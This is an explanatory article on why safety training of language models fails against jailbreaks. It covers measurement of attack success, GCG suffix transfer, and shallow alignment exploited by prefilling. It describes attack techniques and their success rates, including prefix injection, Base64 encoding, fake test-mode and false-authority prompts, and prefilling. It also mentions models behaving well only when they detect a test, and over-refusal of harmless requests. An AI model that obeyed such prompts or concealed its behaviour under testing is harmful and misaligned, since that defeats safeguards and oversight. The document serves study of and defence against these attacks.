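# Apparent and Actual Safety in Aligned Language Models: Good Behaviour and Robustness to Adversarial Prompts

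## What it means for a model to look safe and to be robust

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, fragment by fragment, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. An *aligned* model is one that its developer has trained further to follow the developer's intentions, which nearly always include refusing harmful requests. It will normally refuse an outright request for bomb-making instructions, for example. A *jailbreak* is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Attackers have so far kept finding new jailbreaks.

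Apparent safety and robustness are easy to confuse. A model has *apparent safety* if it behaves well in ordinary use and refuses openly harmful requests. It has *robustness* if that good behaviour holds when someone deliberately searches for an input that breaks it. Apparent safety is much easier to observe, since a tester can check it in a few hours with a list of harmful requests.

### How a model learns to refuse

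Training starts with *pre-training*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a *base model*, which has learned a great deal about the world and about how documents tend to continue. It has no policy on what to help with, so if it is given the first half of a set of instructions, it will tend to supply the rest.

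*Safety training* comes afterwards, as part of a longer stage of fine-tuning. The model first learns to imitate good answers that people have written to sample requests, including refusals. Then people rank several answers to the same request, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning shifts the main model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *RISA* (2026), a paper on correcting mistaken refusals, traces this combination to InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. AI feedback can replace much of the human labour, with the model criticising its own answers against written principles, revising them, and training on the revisions. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a newer method, in which a strong model receives the developer's safety policy together with a request and writes its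 reasoning and answer. The model in training then learns to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone.

This training changes the odds of one answer over another without installing a rule, and the odds can shift back. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured this on Tulu 3, an *open-weight* model (one with public parameters, so anyone can run and alter it) with a separate version for each stage of training. Each version faced three different attacks, with ten tries per request. All three attacks succeeded on every request against the base model, which had never learned to refuse. After the model was trained on examples, the attacks succeeded on 31%, 42% and 50% of requests. Two further rounds of training, on preferred answers and then on tasks with checkable solutions, raised these rates to 54%, 79% and 90%.

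Developers also use *adversarial training*, in which they collect working jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them. This helps, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers need specific examples of a failure to train against it, so the defence tends to lag behind new attacks. One crowd-sourcing effort alone produced more than 60,000 examples of successful attacks on leading models.

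### What the attacker may do

Whether a model counts as robust depends on the *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker can see and change and what resources they have. In older research on fooling image classifiers, the attacker could change each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount, such as 8/255, so teams that adopted the same limit could compare their results. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that no comparable threat model exists for language models. Any text might draw out a harmful answer, so researchers almost never limit what the attacker may type, and "harmful" has no formal definition.

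Each study therefore has to specify whether the attacker can read the model's parameters or only chat with it, how many attempts the attacker gets, and whether the attacker can write the first words of the answer for the model to continue (*prefilling*). It also matters whether the attack is *static*, meaning that it stays the same however the target responds, or *adaptive*, meaning that the attacker revises it after each refusal or designs it against a particular defence.

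Many attacks use indirect phrasing that any user could write, such as putting the request inside a story, asking in a language that was rare in the training data, or breaking the task into small questions. Other attacks come from a search program. The best known, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends a short string to the request and repeatedly swaps pieces of it, using the model's gradients to pick swaps that make the model more likely to begin its reply by complying. At the default settings, this takes 256,000 forward passes through the model for a single request (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*). The resulting string usually looks like gibberish. Finding it requires access to a model's parameters, but a string found on one model sometimes works on another. In a transfer test by Ehghaghi and colleagues, strings found on another model succeeded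 on 15% of requests.

Automated search easily beats people at finding attacks on image classifiers. With language models, at least up to the time when Rando and colleagues wrote, hand-written attacks still found worse inputs than automated ones. Text is discrete, so a search has no smooth gradient to follow. The search also optimizes for a response that opens with agreement, which is only a proxy for the real goal because the model can still refuse in the next sentence. Hand-written attacks are also harder to defend against, since a filter can spot gibberish, but a sentence that a novelist or a nurse might have typed is much harder to screen out. An attacker can also have a second language model reword the prompt in plain prose after each refusal, so the line between human phrasing and machine search is no longer sharp.

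### The average and the worst case

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same input can bring a refusal now and a harmful answer an hour later. Write p(x) for the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to the input x. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability. Let D be the mix of requests that the model meets in ordinary use, openly harmful ones included, and let A(B) be the set of inputs that an attacker with budget B can find under the chosen threat model. Then, for some small tolerance ε:

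- Apparent safety: the average of p(x), over x drawn from D, is below ε.
- Robustness: the maximum of p(x), over x in A(B), is below ε.

A model can look safe in testing without being robust to adversarial prompts. If one input in a million always produces a harmful answer and the rest never do, the average probability of harm is 0.000001, and a test of a few hundred requests will almost certainly find nothing. An attacker who knows the bad input, however, can get a harmful answer every time. Even without attackers, a low average doesn't guarantee safety at scale. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a one-in-a-million risk spread over a million queries a day means about one harmful answer every day.

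Apparent safety is also easier to measure than robustness. A tester can estimate a model's average behaviour from a sample of prompts, but cannot find its worst behaviour over everything an attacker might type in the same way. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) states that even the strongest available attack gives only an upper bound on worst-case robustness. An attack that succeeds proves that the model has a weakness, but if it fails, the tester learns only that this attacker, with this budget, did not find one.

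Jones and colleagues used small tests to forecast the risk in larger ones. They took n queries from a fixed source and looked at the largest p(x) among them (the "worst-query risk"), where p(x) is the chance that query x produces harm. They also looked at the chance that at least one of the n queries produces harm, which is 1 minus the product of all the terms 1 − p(x). The largest values grew with n in a regular way, which made forecasting possible. From 900 queries they predicted the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method is limited because it assumes that the queries in deployment resemble those in the test, and an attacker who adapts tries to find queries that don't.

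The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that it has become more common for models to behave well because they detect a test. This is a different problem from vulnerability to adversarial prompts, because the good behaviour depends on whether the model thinks it is being tested rather than on how someone words the request.

### A hundred tries at one per cent

Budgets matter because small chances add up. Take a disguised request that works 1% of the time, and suppose that every attempt is independent of the others. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, about 0.37. So the chance of at least one success is

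1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63,

and with 500 attempts it is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. A model that refuses 99 times out of 100 looks very safe to someone who asks once, and hardly slows down someone with a script.

Real attempts depend on one another. An attacker learns from reading the refusals, so the fiftieth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. But a provider can notice a stream of near-identical requests and block the account.

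There is also a subtler trouble: 1% is usually an average over many different requests. If it arises because one request in a hundred always works and the others never do, then 100 tries at each will still break only one in a hundred. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built this variation into the arithmetic. They let the success probability differ from request to request, following a flexible curve called a Beta distribution, and showed that for large N the share of requests that fall within N tries is roughly

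1 − C × N^(−α),

where C and α depend on how the probabilities spread out. With one shared probability, the requests still standing dwindle exponentially. Here they dwindle only as a power of N, because the stubborn ones are left over.

The correction makes a practical difference. One tested attack, which scrambles letters and capitals at random, succeeded on 92.6% of harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini within 1,000 tries. Using only the first 100 tries, the corrected formula predicted 89.4%. A simpler method that uses each request's observed success rate predicted 77.2%, because it treats any request that hasn't succeeded in 100 tries as one that never will. Which attack was stronger also depended on the number of tries. The letter-scrambling attack was initially behind one that generates optimised strings, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth try.

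The number of tries can matter even when a harmful request is not disguised. Angell and colleagues put 313 openly harmful requests to five small open-weight models, 10,000 times each, without changing the wording. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer to each request, a judge model (a language model that decides whether an answer is harmful) flagged its answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 sampled answers, 74.0% of the requests had drawn at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Olmo's risk was uneven across requests. If each request had a 0.3% chance of drawing a harmful reply on every try, all of them would have drawn one long before the ten-thousandth try, but more than four fifths never did.

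### What an attack success rate measures

The standard measure in this field is the *attack success rate*. As *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains, this is usually the share of harmful *goals* for which the attack obtained a harmful answer, rather than the share of attacks that succeed. A goal commonly counts as met if any one of K answers is judged harmful. The result therefore depends on the number of tries, the list of goals and the judge. Beyer and colleagues (2025) examined the whole testing process and found noise or bias at every stage.

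Attack success rates depend partly on how many attempts are counted. Some attacks refine one input and test it once, while others try many and count the best result. Papers often compare the two kinds of result directly. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a case in which one method scored 89% and GCG 31% on the same model. The 89% came from the best of 392 answers per request, the 31% from a single answer. With 392 answers, a request that has a 1% chance of succeeding each time will succeed at least once 98% of the time. They then sent Llama 2 a set of undisguised requests 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up, and reached 83%. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, under a similar though not identical judge. The number of attempts allowed also doesn't show how much effort an attacker needs. Ehghaghi and colleagues note that, with a budget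 of ten attempts, a model that complies at once and one that complies on the tenth attempt both score 100%.

The choice of requests can make safety tests unreliable in two ways. First, test sets are small, typically 100 to 500 requests, and researchers often use only part of them, sometimes as few as 40. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if 75 of 150 requests succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, so two defences with measured rates ten points apart may not actually differ. Second, some requests labelled "harmful" are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found questions about how to use adult dating apps in a published set of 160. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten prompts on political activities.

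Mundane details of the set-up also affect an attack's measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack on Llama-3.1-8B with several set-ups that a competent researcher might have chosen in good faith. Success ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In a separate test on Llama 2, mishandling one invisible whitespace character cut the rate by 28%.

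The method used to judge whether an attack succeeded can matter more than all of this. Early studies counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and many later ones use a model as the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored eight attacks on three small open-weight models in three ways: by matching refusal phrases, with a trained classifier, and with a language model that rates how specific and convincing the answer is. The table gives the share of 50 harmful requests for which the attack counted as a success. The first three rows average over the three models, and the last covers Llama 2 alone.

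| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No disguise, 100 tries | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Translation ranks as either the best or the worst of the eight attacks, depending on the scoring method. When Nguyen and colleagues read the final answers from one of the models, they found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English, which is not a refusal but gives no help with the request. The classifier is not consistently the stricter or the more lenient judge either. For the undisguised requests, they also informally checked the answers by eye and estimated the true success rate at about 42%, close to the judge model's 50%. The same requests had scored zero with all three methods when each was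 asked only once.

Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes do not cancel out. If α is now the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

(true-positive rate × α) + (false-positive rate × (1 − α)).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge's errors are distributed differently for the two systems, their measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens in practice. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million answers, and the judges differed by up to 25% on particular attacks and up to 24% between models.

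Over repeated tries, a judge's false alarms accumulate just as real successes do. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success over 10,000 independent harmless answers to the same request. The figures from Angell and colleagues therefore depend heavily on how rarely their judge errs, and Beyer and colleagues recommend that a person read the supposed successes.

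They also call for testing every defence for *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to pop a balloon by stabbing it. Without this test, a model that refuses everything would get the best possible score, because its attack success rate is zero.

Beyer and colleagues concede that small, cheap tests can be good enough when the effect is large. The effect is very large for the Chinese models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refuse nearly every direct request but fail nearly every time under attack. An error of eight points either way would not overturn such a finding. A bad judge still could, because in the translation test the choice of judge alone moved the result by 93 points.

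## GPT-4 and Claude in 2023: two explanations of why safety training fails

By the spring of 2023, the leading chatbots refused nearly every openly harmful request, and their users were sharing jailbreaks on public websites. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) offered two explanations of why these jailbreaks worked, then used the explanations to design new jailbreaks and tested whether they worked better. The models they attacked and most of the individual tricks are now out of date, but researchers still use the two explanations.

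### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

A chatbot learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These behaviours are usually compatible. Wei and colleagues used the term *competing objectives* for cases where they conflict because an attacker has written a prompt that the model can refuse only by going against another behaviour that training rewarded.

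A crossword site's chatbot might be trained to do what users ask but never to reveal a solution. A user asks for 7 down and says the reply must be a single seven-letter word. Any polite refusal would break that instruction. If the chatbot's training to follow instructions outweighs its training to withhold solutions, it will reveal the answer.

In one real attack, *prefix injection*, the user asks the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. The model complies because the request looks harmless and training has penalised it for refusing harmless instructions. It then tends to continue without refusing, because in its pre-training text a refusal rarely follows an enthusiastic yes. In another attack, *refusal suppression*, the user forbids the usual wording of refusals.

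*Mismatched generalisation* occurs because pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, leaving a model with abilities that its training to refuse didn't cover. Suppose thousands of English examples trained the crossword chatbot not to reveal answers. It also learned to read Welsh in pre-training, so someone who asks for 7 down in Welsh may get the answer. There is no conflict between objectives in this case, because the training to refuse doesn't affect the response.

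The paper's main example is Base64, a standard code that rewrites text as a string of letters and digits. Large models learned to read it from web text, but their safety training probably contained no requests written in it. Wei and colleagues list many other possibilities, including simple ciphers, synonyms for sensitive words, words split into pieces and unusual output formats.

The two explanations are easier to separate in theory than in an actual attack. Encoding both the request and the reply in Base64 worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 9% when only the request was encoded and 6% when only the reply was. Wei and colleagues infer that whether a model refuses depends partly on what it has written so far, which an encoded reply obscures. Prefix injection also exploits this dependence on earlier output.

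### What the attacks achieved

Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, all released in spring 2023. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 answered disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. The attacker could only chat with the model, without seeing its parameters or changing its system prompt.

The first test set had 32 harmful requests, made up of all 16 examples that OpenAI had published from its own testing of GPT-4 and 16 adapted from Anthropic's. Getting the models to answer them should have been hard, because the companies had used such examples to guide safety training. The researchers tried 30 methods, including some controls, then read the responses themselves and marked each one as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. The table gives the share of the 32 requests that drew an on-topic answer.

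| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Best role-play prompt from a jailbreak-sharing site | 75% | 0% |
| Largest combination of techniques | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% |

The last row describes an attacker who can try all 28 attacks on every request and succeeds if any of them works. The combination's figure comes from a single attack. The combination also succeeded on 93% of a second set of 317 requests for GPT-4 and 87% for Claude. GPT-4 had written these requests, and the researchers did not look at them until they had collected the data.

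Two controls tested the first explanation more directly. When the researchers replaced the agreeable opening with a plain greeting, prefix injection's successes on GPT-4 fell from seven to two. When they inverted the rules in refusal suppression, so that the model was encouraged to apologise, successes fell from eight to none. With only 32 requests, the first drop is weak evidence, but the second is harder to attribute to chance.

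Claude's results suggest that training a model against one type of attack has limits. Every role-play attack on Claude failed, and there are signs that Anthropic had trained it specifically against harmful role-play. But Claude also refused a harmless request under the same role-play prompts, so it had apparently learned to reject the role-play format rather than to recognise harm. It remained vulnerable to the other methods.

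The strength of combined attacks is bad for defenders because a few simple tricks can be combined in very many ways. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that techniques a model withstands one at a time can succeed together because safety training did not cover the combination.

Attacks based on the two explanations beat most of those that users had found by trial and error, which supports the explanations. But neither company had published its training data, so Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their account only indirectly. Nobody outside the companies could check, for example, how much Base64 the safety training contained. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two explanations a prominent hypothesis and described the causes as insufficiently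 understood.

### Whether larger models would be safer

Wei and colleagues argued that making models bigger would not help. For competing objectives, they pointed to the quantity that training maximised in InstructGPT, which they took to be the basis for GPT-4. In outline it is

reward − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to pre-training text),

where β and γ are weights that the developer chooses. The second and third terms hold the model close to its old habits even while the first is teaching it to refuse. A bigger model trained on the same formula faces the same trade-off.

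That argument shows that a trade-off exists, but not how it must be resolved. A large enough reward for refusing could outweigh the other two terms on any kind of input that the training includes. It may not do so on inputs that the training leaves out, so the account of why safety training fails depends heavily on the second explanation.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" argued that scale could worsen mismatched generalization, where safety training does not cover everything a model can do, because each new ability can allow harmful requests in another form. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read Base64, and 91% of its replies to requests encoded that way were unclear, while 3% were harmful. GPT-4 could read Base64 and gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests. But a role-play prompt that worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 worked on 97% of those to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the more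 capable model was not more vulnerable to every attack.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, directly tested whether larger models are harder to fool, using models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They turned most of these into simple classifiers, such as spam detectors, and attacked them with GCG, the search program that appends an optimised string. Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not others. When the task was classifying film reviews, the attack fooled a model with 7.6 million parameters nearly every time and one with 12 billion less than 20% of the time. In spam detection, one model was easier to fool than another that was less than a fiftieth of its size.

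With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to become robust, although each example required more computing power. If attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker gained an advantage at every size tested, but a smaller one against larger models. Howe and colleagues think that the advantage could eventually pass to the defender. The models were small and did mostly simple tasks, so they were very different from a modern chatbot. Still, the results suggest that Wei and colleagues were right that size is not enough, but a little too pessimistic about how much size can help when combined with safety training.

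The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared commercial models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Robustness seemed to depend on how much work the developer had put into defences. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system, and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

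Part of that work went into training models to reason from the developer's written safety policy. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* faults older methods for leaving the model to infer the rules from examples. If mismatched generalisation is the problem, teaching the rules themselves looks like a sensible remedy, since a rule against revealing solutions applies in Welsh as well as in English. The remedy is not complete, however, as the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

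Wei and colleagues also argued for *safety-capability parity*, the principle that safeguards have to be as sophisticated as the model they guard. For example, a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a request written in it. The argument still holds, and the institute gives much the same warning about conversations in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't interpret. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) describes attacks that exploit this gap with disguises that take more computing power to undo than the filter has available, but no more than the main model has.

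However, a defender may not need strict parity. A weak filter can block whatever it cannot read, although this means refusing some harmless messages. For a chatbot, occasionally refusing a harmless message in Base64 seems a minor problem, but refusing messages in Welsh would be a bigger one.

Scale also affects how good a jailbroken model's answers are, which the 2023 tests could not show because Wei and colleagues did not score answers for accuracy. Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, which limits the harm. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured this loss with 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using harmless biology questions as a stand-in for harmful ones. More capable models lost less. Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost very little under nearly all the attacks, though losses tended to persist on tasks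 that needed a lot of reasoning. A successful jailbreak is therefore more useful to an attacker on a stronger model, even if it is no easier to find.

### Optimised strings that transferred between models

People devised most of the attacks in *Jailbroken* by hand. In the same month, July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which automates the search for attacks. GCG looks for a string that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing to the request and restating it, which is also the aim of prefix injection. A model that has begun this way usually goes on to comply, a weakness that later researchers called shallow safety training.

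They wanted one string that would work for many requests and, if possible, on many models. So the program looked for the string that minimised

the sum, over requests and models, of −log p(agreeing opening | request + string).

The models are more likely to start by agreeing when this sum is smaller. The search used 25 harmful requests and a single open-weight chatbot, Vicuna-7B, and produced a string that worked on 98% of 100 new requests.

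Zou and colleagues got a surprising result when they optimised strings on small open-weight models and tried them on commercial models, whose parameters they could not see. The table gives success rates over 388 requests. The last column counts a request as a success if any of three short strings worked, or if the long string made by joining them did.

| Target | Request alone | Best short string | Any of four strings |
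|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

If strings transfer like this, keeping a model's parameters secret gives little protection, because anyone can run the search on a freely available model and paste the result into a commercial chatbot.

Zou and colleagues pointed out that Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which made it in some sense a copy of GPT-3.5. Attacks on image classifiers were already known to transfer much more easily between a model and its copy. That could explain why GPT-3.5 did so badly and Claude 2 so well. It doesn't obviously explain the results for Claude 1 or PaLM 2, although counting the worst of eight answers also raised PaLM 2's attack success rate.

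One of the researchers reworded by hand the requests that had still failed on GPT-3.5, spending up to 30 seconds on each. Nearly all of them then succeeded.

### When the strings do and do not transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, retested the claim on 13 open-weight models. They optimised new strings on the same source models Zou and colleagues used, and measured how much each string raised the share of harmful answers. Some strings worked on some models, but the average rise was close to zero on six models that developers had trained for safety using people's preferences between answers. Strings did not transfer even between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2's chat model.

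When Meade and colleagues copied the original set-up, they got similar figures for the open-weight models that both teams had studied. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. So the original figures hold, but for a narrower range of models than the word "universal" in the title might suggest.

Meade and colleagues also found that models that had learned to refuse only by imitating examples were much less robust to attack than two models trained on preferences. The imitating models included several of the 13 and others that the researchers trained themselves. One of these, a Llama 2 base model trained on answers from the Llama 2 chat model, looked almost as safe as the preference-trained models on lists of plainly harmful requests. But after 100 steps of search, adversarial strings raised the share of harmful answers by 40 percentage points or more on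 the imitating models, and did not raise it on the preference-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β.

The evidence that preference training makes models robust is weaker than it looks. In one controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data by each method, and both versions were about equally easy to break. They suspect that the model was too small or the data too poor. They may be right, but the main result still depends on comparing models that differ in many other ways. People had also tested some of the robust models extensively with attacks before release. On Tulu 3, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often after preference training and the stage that followed it. The behaviour that the preferences reward probably matters at least as much as the method.

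Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked inside the models for a reason. When a model reads a request, its internal state at a given layer is a long list of numbers, or vector. Take the average vector for harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones, and the result, v, is the *refusal direction*. Earlier work had found that adding v makes a model refuse harmless requests, and that subtracting it suppresses refusals of harmful ones. If a is the model's state after the bare request and a′ its state after the request plus a string, then the string's push away from refusal is

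a · v − a′ · v.

Ball and colleagues made 100 strings for each of 100 requests on each of four open-weight models, then tried the strings on other requests. Transfer was more likely when the string's push was large and when the request without the string was only weakly connected to v. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests mattered surprisingly little. Strings made on Llama 3.2, which is harder to break, worked better on Qwen than strings made on Qwen worked on Llama.

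That would fit both sides of the dispute. A string that overcomes one model's refusals may also overcome another's if those are weak, and fail if they are strong. The finding is still only a correlation in small models, and outsiders cannot run the same measurement on a commercial model.

More recent commercial models seem to resist adversarial strings optimised on other models. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) optimised strings on the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. They studied *prompt injection*, which is related to jailbreaking but distinct from it: the attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The strings succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5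 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though Hofer and colleagues had kept only tasks on which the strings worked against the original model. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 7.7% for strings meant to work across many tasks.

Fixed, hand-made disguises from 2023, such as encodings, split words and stock role-play, now almost never work on the best-defended models. In Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), they succeeded in under 0.2% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Persuasive rewording and automated search that learns from refusals still get through. Other leading models are less well defended. In FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), recombined versions of known techniques broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

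## DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro: near-perfect refusal, near-total failure under attack

Two of the most capable open-weight models of 2026 are much easier to break than the best-defended commercial ones. In *Security Stress Test*, a study for the research non-profit FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request. The researchers then tried three attacks, none of which required skill in machine learning.

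| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak: pretends that the model is in an unrestricted test mode | 100% | 15 minutes | User's message |
| False authority: invents a user with special permission | 99.6% | 45 minutes | User's message, system message |
| Prefilling: starts the answer with a fake safety check that approves the request | 99.6% | 150 minutes | User's message, system message, start of the answer |

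All three attacks scored at least 98% in every subject area. Somebody had written the first one for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and posted it on social media, and it worked on the successor unchanged. The researchers ran all three through DeepSeek's own online service, so an attacker would not have needed the hardware to run the model.

Six months later, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported much the same for a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. The model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% when the researchers wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text every time.

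The post on DeepSeek gives neither the number of requests nor how the answers were judged, and a lenient judge can greatly inflate a success rate. Lenient judging probably doesn't explain the result, though, because a larger FAR.AI study with strict judging, described below, found success rates above 90% on earlier models from both companies.

The test-mode and false-authority attacks fit the idea of competing objectives, because they set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Prefilling needs a further explanation, since it can work even when the request is not disguised.

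### Why the first words matter so much

The words and fragments that a language model writes one at a time are called *tokens*. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the request and everything written so far, and picks one. If x is the request and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

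Suppose a model with no safety training opens its reply to some harmful request by agreeing 60% of the time, and after agreeing gives real help 95% of the time. It then gives harmful help on 57% of tries. Safety training could lower either rate. If it cuts the rate of agreement to 0.1% but doesn't change how often the model helps after agreeing, the model gives harmful help less than once in a thousand tries and will pass any ordinary test. But an attacker who can write the opening of the reply can make it agree every time, and so gets harmful help 95% of the time.

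These figures are invented, but *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that real safety training works largely in this way, a problem it calls *shallow safety alignment*. The paper mainly studies the 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. It compares the base and safety-trained versions of each on 330 harmful requests.

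The safety-trained models nearly always refused in the same words. Llama 2 began with one of two stock phrases on 96.1% of the requests, and Gemma with a single phrase on 96.7%. Qi and colleagues then put a refusal phrase at the start of answers from the base models, which have had no safety training. Without the phrase, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. With the most effective phrase, an apology followed by the start of a refusal, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. A base model therefore looks safe when it is made to begin with an apology, because people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to comply.

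To see whether safety training had taken this shortcut, the researchers fed both versions of each model the same harmful answers, token by token. At each position k they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

Σ p_safe(v) × log( p_safe(v) / p_base(v) ),

where the sum runs over every possible next token v, and both models have seen the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Further into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model was predicting roughly what the base model would.

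On its own this would be weak evidence, since two models may well agree more once the direction of a text is clear. Prefilling is a more direct test. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 continued harmfully for 42.1% of requests. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%, not far below the base model's 68.6%.

Qi and colleagues also explained why training would produce this result. People who write answers for a model to imitate don't start explaining a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded only for answers it produces itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has little chance to correct what would follow one.

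The same account explains several other attacks. GCG searches for a string that makes the model begin its answer agreeably, which amounts to indirect prefilling. Asking many times with the randomness turned up sometimes produces a different first word by chance. Further training on harmful examples also mostly affects the first tokens. Qi and colleagues raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% with six training steps on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs.

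### Training a model to recover

If the trouble is that models never see a bad start followed by a refusal, the obvious remedy is to show them some. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 *safety recovery examples*, each consisting of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. Half the time k was zero, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. Training minimised

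−log p(refusal | request, first k tokens of the harmful answer),

together with a second term that kept the model's answers to harmless requests as they were. The examples read very oddly, with a refusal cutting into the middle of a set of instructions, which is why ordinary training data would not contain them.

The table shows the share of requests that drew a harmful answer from Llama 2 before and after this extra training.

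| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
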